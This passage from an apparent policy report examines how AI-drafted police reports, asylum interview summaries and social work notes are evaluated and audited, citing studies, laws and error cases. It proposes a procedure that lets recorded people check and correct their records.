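| Sampling | 200 meetings drawn at random from 1,900 recorded in March, one per family; 12% of families had refused recording |
| Review standard | Full instruction attached; two human raters; a lenient review of 50 notes also attached |
| Denominator | 200 notes for the overall rate; 540 contested points for the second rate |
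| Human baseline | Workers' own notes of 60 of the same meetings, with the same raters and instruction |
| Result and interval | 34% of AI notes had at least one error (95% interval 27% to 41%) |

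## Auditing police reports, asylum summaries and social work records

A police officer checking an AI report of an arrest may benefit from a mistake in it, while doctors rarely gain anything from a mistake in an AI note. If the suspect says that the officer shoved him, the same officer decides whether the draft describes this accurately, and prosecutors may then rely on the report. Someone the police stop and let go may never learn that a report exists.

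Asylum and social work records raise the same problem. Home Office staff read the summary of an asylum interview, and if the applicant appeals a refusal, the Home Office opposes them. The social worker who approves the note about Dana and Luis may later advise a court on where their son should live.

A police report is often the only official record of an incident, according to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025). The police report affects whether a suspect stays in custody before trial and what plea bargain they can get, often before any lawyer has tested it in court. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association says that police narratives too often become "the default truth". Auditors of these records therefore have to check whether an official's corrections make a draft more accurate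 or only more favourable to the official.

### How Draft One writes a police report

Police are adopting report-writing software before anyone has tested it much. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites two American departments that routinely analysed body-camera audio with software whose accuracy nobody had assessed.

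The best-documented product is Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, most of whom work for Axon, describe the process:

1. The officer uploads the footage and enters details such as the type of incident and the severity of the charge. The language model does not use these details, so they cannot influence the draft.
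2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. The model writes a draft from the transcript, with markers such as "[INSERT method of speed determination]" where it needs more information.
4. The officer has to edit every marker, and then sign the report with their full name.

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that when people talk at the same time, the software may attribute one person's words to another. In a dispute, that error could make an accusation look like a confession.

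The software also doesn't use the video, so it misses anything that nobody says aloud. The US Justice Department's COPS Office notes that officers are encouraged to narrate events as they happen. This fills gaps, but it lets one party add claims to the source record. If an officer says "He's reaching for something", the transcript includes those words whether or not the suspect moved, but it won't show a suspect silently raising his hands. An auditor should treat the narration as a claim attributed to the officer and check it against the video.

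Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* opens with a sample draft about a speeding stop, in which one sentence begins "The driver acknowledged the infraction". The driver may have said "Yes, I was speeding", or only "Oh, sorry, I didn't know", which is much weaker evidence of an admission. A reader of the report can't tell which. The draft is also in the first person, so an officer who signs it unchanged is giving the software's interpretation as his or her own testimony.

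### Axon's tests of quality and racial bias

For its quality study, Axon compared 59 reports that officers had written alone with 59 that officers had edited from Draft One drafts. The two sets covered similar types of incident, but not the same incidents. Twenty-four outside experts in fields such as law enforcement, criminal law and equity scored the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written. Two experts scored each report.

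| Quality | Officer alone | Officer with Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019) were statistically significant. Even these are weak evidence, because a strict correction for five comparisons would require p below 0.01. Officers who chose to use the software may also have been better writers already.

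More seriously, none of the five scales measures faithfulness. Axon says it gave the experts the reports but doesn't mention footage or transcripts. A report could omit everything a suspect said in his own defence and still score 5 for completeness, because an expert with only the report wouldn't know he had said it.

Axon also counted "very active" words about suspects, such as "run" as opposed to "walk". Draft One reports scored 0.76 on this measure and officers' own reports 1.9. Axon suggests that using fewer such words may better protect the presumption of innocence. But if the suspect ran, "ran" is the right word, and the audio alone may not show that he did.

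The racial bias tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. In Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), staff took 382 sample reports and changed one word in each transcript, so that the suspect was Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. They compared the drafts for completeness, incriminating words and consistency with the transcript. A second test applied the same measures to transcripts that didn't mention race and took the suspect's race from the report form. Neither test found a statistically significant difference.

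Changing one word is a good way to isolate the effect of a racial label. However, Axon's post gives no error rates or confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the tests could have missed. The first test also starts from a written transcript, so it would not reveal whether the software misheard some dialects more often, as Philadelphia's court reporters misheard African American English. Both tests compare suspects with other suspects, so a product that favoured the officer over every suspect equally would pass.

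### What senior officers thought of the reports

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues independently tested the quality of police reports. They recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports. The officers made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, 20 of the reports had started as Draft One drafts.

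The reviewers found no significant difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read.

This is better evidence than Axon's comparison, because the reports came from a randomised trial and the researchers were independent. But the accuracy result is also weak after accounting for the number of comparisons. Adams and colleagues add that the AI-assisted reports did worse on all six qualities they measured. If the six results were separate coin tosses, they would all point the same way only about 3% of the time. But they are not separate, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on several qualities.

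Adams calls the outcome "perceived accuracy", which is the right name because a sergeant can notice that a report contradicts itself or sounds implausible, but not that it leaves out a denial. The study is more informative about supervision. Reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, but approved the same share of them as of the others, about 22%. A department therefore can't rely on supervisors to identify AI drafts or to stop the incomplete ones.

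### Why outsiders cannot audit the edits

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals and concluded that nobody could meaningfully audit the use of Draft One. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs showed that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed.

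Some departments could not find their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for that text. Axon kept its own record of which reports officers had written with its software.

An Axon product manager said the company does not store the original draft "by design", to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. The comparison fails because a word processor adds no claims of its own. If Draft One writes that the driver acknowledged the infraction and the officer deletes it, the deletion is evidence that the software misheard or overstated something, whereas if the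 officer adds that sentence, the addition is evidence about the officer.

An invented audit of 100 reports shows what the missing drafts could reveal. The auditor compares each draft and each final report with the footage, and notes whom each error favours:

| Errors that favour | In the drafts | Corrected by officers | Left in the final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| The suspect | 10 | 6 | 4 |
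| **Total** | **40** | **12** | **28** |

The officers corrected 30% of the errors. They corrected most of those that hurt them but few of those that helped them, so the share of errors in their favour rose from 75% to 86%. With only the final reports, the auditor would see the slant but couldn't tell how much of it came from the software.

Careful review also takes time, which is what Axon promises to save. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Adams's earlier trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no meaningful time savings. Matthew Barter, the police lieutenant who worked on the trial, thinks this was partly because officers spent time checking and correcting the drafts. Axon, citing the experience of many agencies, replied that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after a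 three-month trial. EFF quotes their deputy chief as saying that reviewing drafts used up time the software had saved. A department that reports large savings should check how much its officers are editing the drafts.

### Errors in a draft can change what an officer remembers

An officer who reads a fluent AI draft may start to remember the draft instead of the event, a risk the ACLU considers impossible to solve even in theory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues tested how an AI-generated report affected 432 people who had read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident a day earlier (*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, 2026). In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers report that errors distorted people's memories and perceptions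 of the incident. Two safeguards, including active review, gave only partial protection.

The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was present should remember it better. Even so, the effect resembles what happened to listeners who read a suggested transcript before hearing a recording. As a simple precaution, officers can write or dictate their own short account before they open the draft. This account won't be neutral, but it will come from the officer's memory rather than the software's text.

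Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a scene. The prosecutors' office stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives. One error isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but it shows that an officer's signature doesn't guarantee that even an obvious mistake will be caught.

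### Laws on disclosure and drafts

California's SB 524 has applied since January 1, 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police agencies must:

- name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it;
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are true and correct;
- keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report;
- keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

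Draft One, as EFF described it in 2025, could not have met the third requirement. EFF says that preserving the first draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote.

The law only partly enables the hypothetical audit above. Agencies must identify the footage, but they don't have to keep it for as long as the report. If an officer generates several drafts, the agency need only keep the first. The person recorded has no right under it to correct anything, and the officer who signs to confirm the facts is still a party to the encounter. Independent researchers may struggle to get the reports at all, because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as a separate EFF article explains.

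Utah was the first state to require disclosure of AI use in police reports, and California became the second in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports*. Utah's *S.B. 205*, a 2026 bill, would make agencies publish their AI policies and how they use certain settings. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares four states' AI laws that affect the police. The Texas and Colorado laws it describes cover matters such as biometric identification and automated decisions, while California's directly addresses the reliability of reports.

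### Asylum interview summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots of the department's interview summariser in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first pilot and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Technical specialists checked the summaries for accuracy before decision-makers saw them, and removed the 9% they found to be inaccurate or missing information.

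The evaluation doesn't report how serious an error had to be for a summary to fail the check, or how many of these summaries had omissions. The other results cover only the summaries that passed. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found similar quality with and without the tool, but this doesn't show what would have happened if decision-makers had received the 9% that failed.

The survey results are also uncertain because few people replied. In the first pilot, 26 of the 60 people responded, and 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. If the 23% comes from the survey, it represents six people, and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 42%. The second survey got six replies, so the Home Office left it out.

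The summaries did not include references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, so a decision-maker who doubted one sentence might have to search for a long time to check it. Some decision-makers said this reduced the time they saved. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

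Users still reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than the comparison group. Decision-makers must read all the evidence, and they could do so in less time if the summary helps them find their way around a long transcript. But some may also be reading less closely, which the pilot didn't measure. In interviews, users said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often don't notice such an influence.

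The evaluation reports no accuracy check by applicants, who could have spotted errors that a specialist would miss. Suppose an applicant says soldiers came "near the end of winter, maybe March", and the summary gives only "March". If a newspaper dates the raid to February, the applicant seems to contradict it, although the original answer allowed for either month. An applicant who spoke through an interpreter might also catch errors in the English transcript.

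In June 2026, after the full rollout in April, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group reported that applicants were not told about the tool and could not see or correct their summaries. Its October report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, found no change. It also reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that samples had a higher error rate than the pilot.

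A small random sample can be enough to estimate an error rate, but it can't stop bad summaries from reaching decision-makers. Even at the pilot's 9% rate, 1,000 summaries would include about 90 that specialists would have removed, and a 0.3% check would cover only three of the 1,000.

The legal challenge has not yet produced a ruling on this evidence. In March 2026, three barristers concluded in an 84-page opinion that aspects of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful, particularly when applicants didn't know about it, EIN reported. They cited duties of fairness, data protection and equality. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, and its *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* says the opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants. The opinion is legal argument and does not bind the Home Office.

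The borders inspectorate may also investigate the asylum tools. It asked Open Rights Group for information while planning next year's inspections but would not confirm what they will cover, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy. It has promised to publish updated evaluations.

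### What interviews with social workers can show

For its report *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, says the group included managers and the interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Many social workers welcomed the time that AI transcription tools saved them. But Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports the institute's view that councils' evaluation was "limited and light-touch" and focused more on efficiency than on the effects on people.

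The most alarming finding was that AI tools had falsely recorded suicidal thoughts. If Luis's note contained this error, a court might restrict his contact with his son, and he might not know why.

Interviews are good for discovering kinds of error that nobody had thought to test for, and they can show how people check notes in practice. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what human review involves. Given these differences, an auditor would test several teams instead of assuming that one team's checking was typical.

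Interviews can't provide an error rate. If each of the 39 workers interviewed had used a tool for 100 notes, a single false report of suicidal thoughts could be the only one in 3,900 notes, or only the one that somebody noticed. Workers are also more likely to notice an invented suicide risk than a missing denial, because a note without the denial looks normal. The people who use social care would be best placed to notice that a denial was missing, but they were not among the 39.

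### What each evaluation leaves unmeasured

| Evaluation | What it measured | What a contested record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Axon, quality | Experts' ratings of finished reports | A check that the suspect's account reached the report |
| Axon, racial bias | Differences between suspects of different races | A comparison of suspect and officer within each report |
| Adams and colleagues | Supervisors' ratings and approvals | A comparison with the footage |
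| Home Office | Time, decision quality and users' views, after specialists removed bad summaries | Error rates in live use, and a check by applicants |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Social workers' experiences | Error rates, and the views of people in the notes |

None of the five papers shows how often a summary misrepresented a contested point. This would not be hard to measure for police reports or asylum summaries, since they can be checked against the footage or transcript.

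### A procedure for records that may be used against someone

The same checks can be part of producing the record. In this version of the handover note, every sentence has a source reference and every contested point has both accounts:

| Sentence | Turns |
|---|---|
| Dana said that Luis left the boy on the step for an hour; Luis said it was ten minutes. | 1, 2 |
| Luis said that he had apologised; Dana answered that he had said "fine, sorry". | 2, 3 |
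| Luis said, "I can't do this any more"; when the worker asked whether he meant the handovers, he said, "All of it." | 4–6 |
| Dana said that Luis "gets like this when he drinks"; he said that he had not had a drink since March. | 7, 8 |
| The worker will ring both parents on Thursday. | 9 |

Each reference includes both the claim and the reply, because turn 1 alone would seem to confirm the hour. For a police report, each reference should be a time in the footage, so that a lawyer can watch that moment.

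This 84-word note is longer than the 50-word meeting because almost everything the parents say is disputed. In an hour-long meeting, the summariser could shorten the undisputed parts as usual and treat only the disputed parts this way.

The organisation should keep every draft, from the first AI version to the final one, and a log of who changed what. It should also keep the recording until the time for corrections and appeals has passed. Without the recording, an auditor can see that an officer deleted a sentence but not whether the sentence was faithful to the conversation.

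The person recorded should then get the note, the references and a way to reply, in a language they understand. Someone who was not at the encounter checks each correction they propose against the recording. If the recording supports it, the organisation changes the note and tells everyone who received the old version. If the recording is unclear, the organisation keeps both versions in the file. The original note should always stay on record, because a court may need to know what the official believed when they made a decision.

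Each setting needs its own rules for this step:

- **Police.** A suspect's correction is a new statement that prosecutors might use, so the suspect should be able to consult a lawyer first and to say nothing. The report should not treat silence as agreement.
- **Asylum.** The applicant should get the summary and the transcript before the decision, with time to go through them with a lawyer or interpreter. Correcting "March" after a refusal is much harder.
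- **Social work.** Each parent should see what was said in their presence, but not what the other told the worker privately. If Dana had disclosed violence in a separate call, sending Luis the full note could put her in danger.

An auditor should report how many people received their notes, how many replied and how many corrections the recording supported. Because silence is weak evidence that a note is accurate, the auditor should also check a random sample of notes from people who didn't reply.
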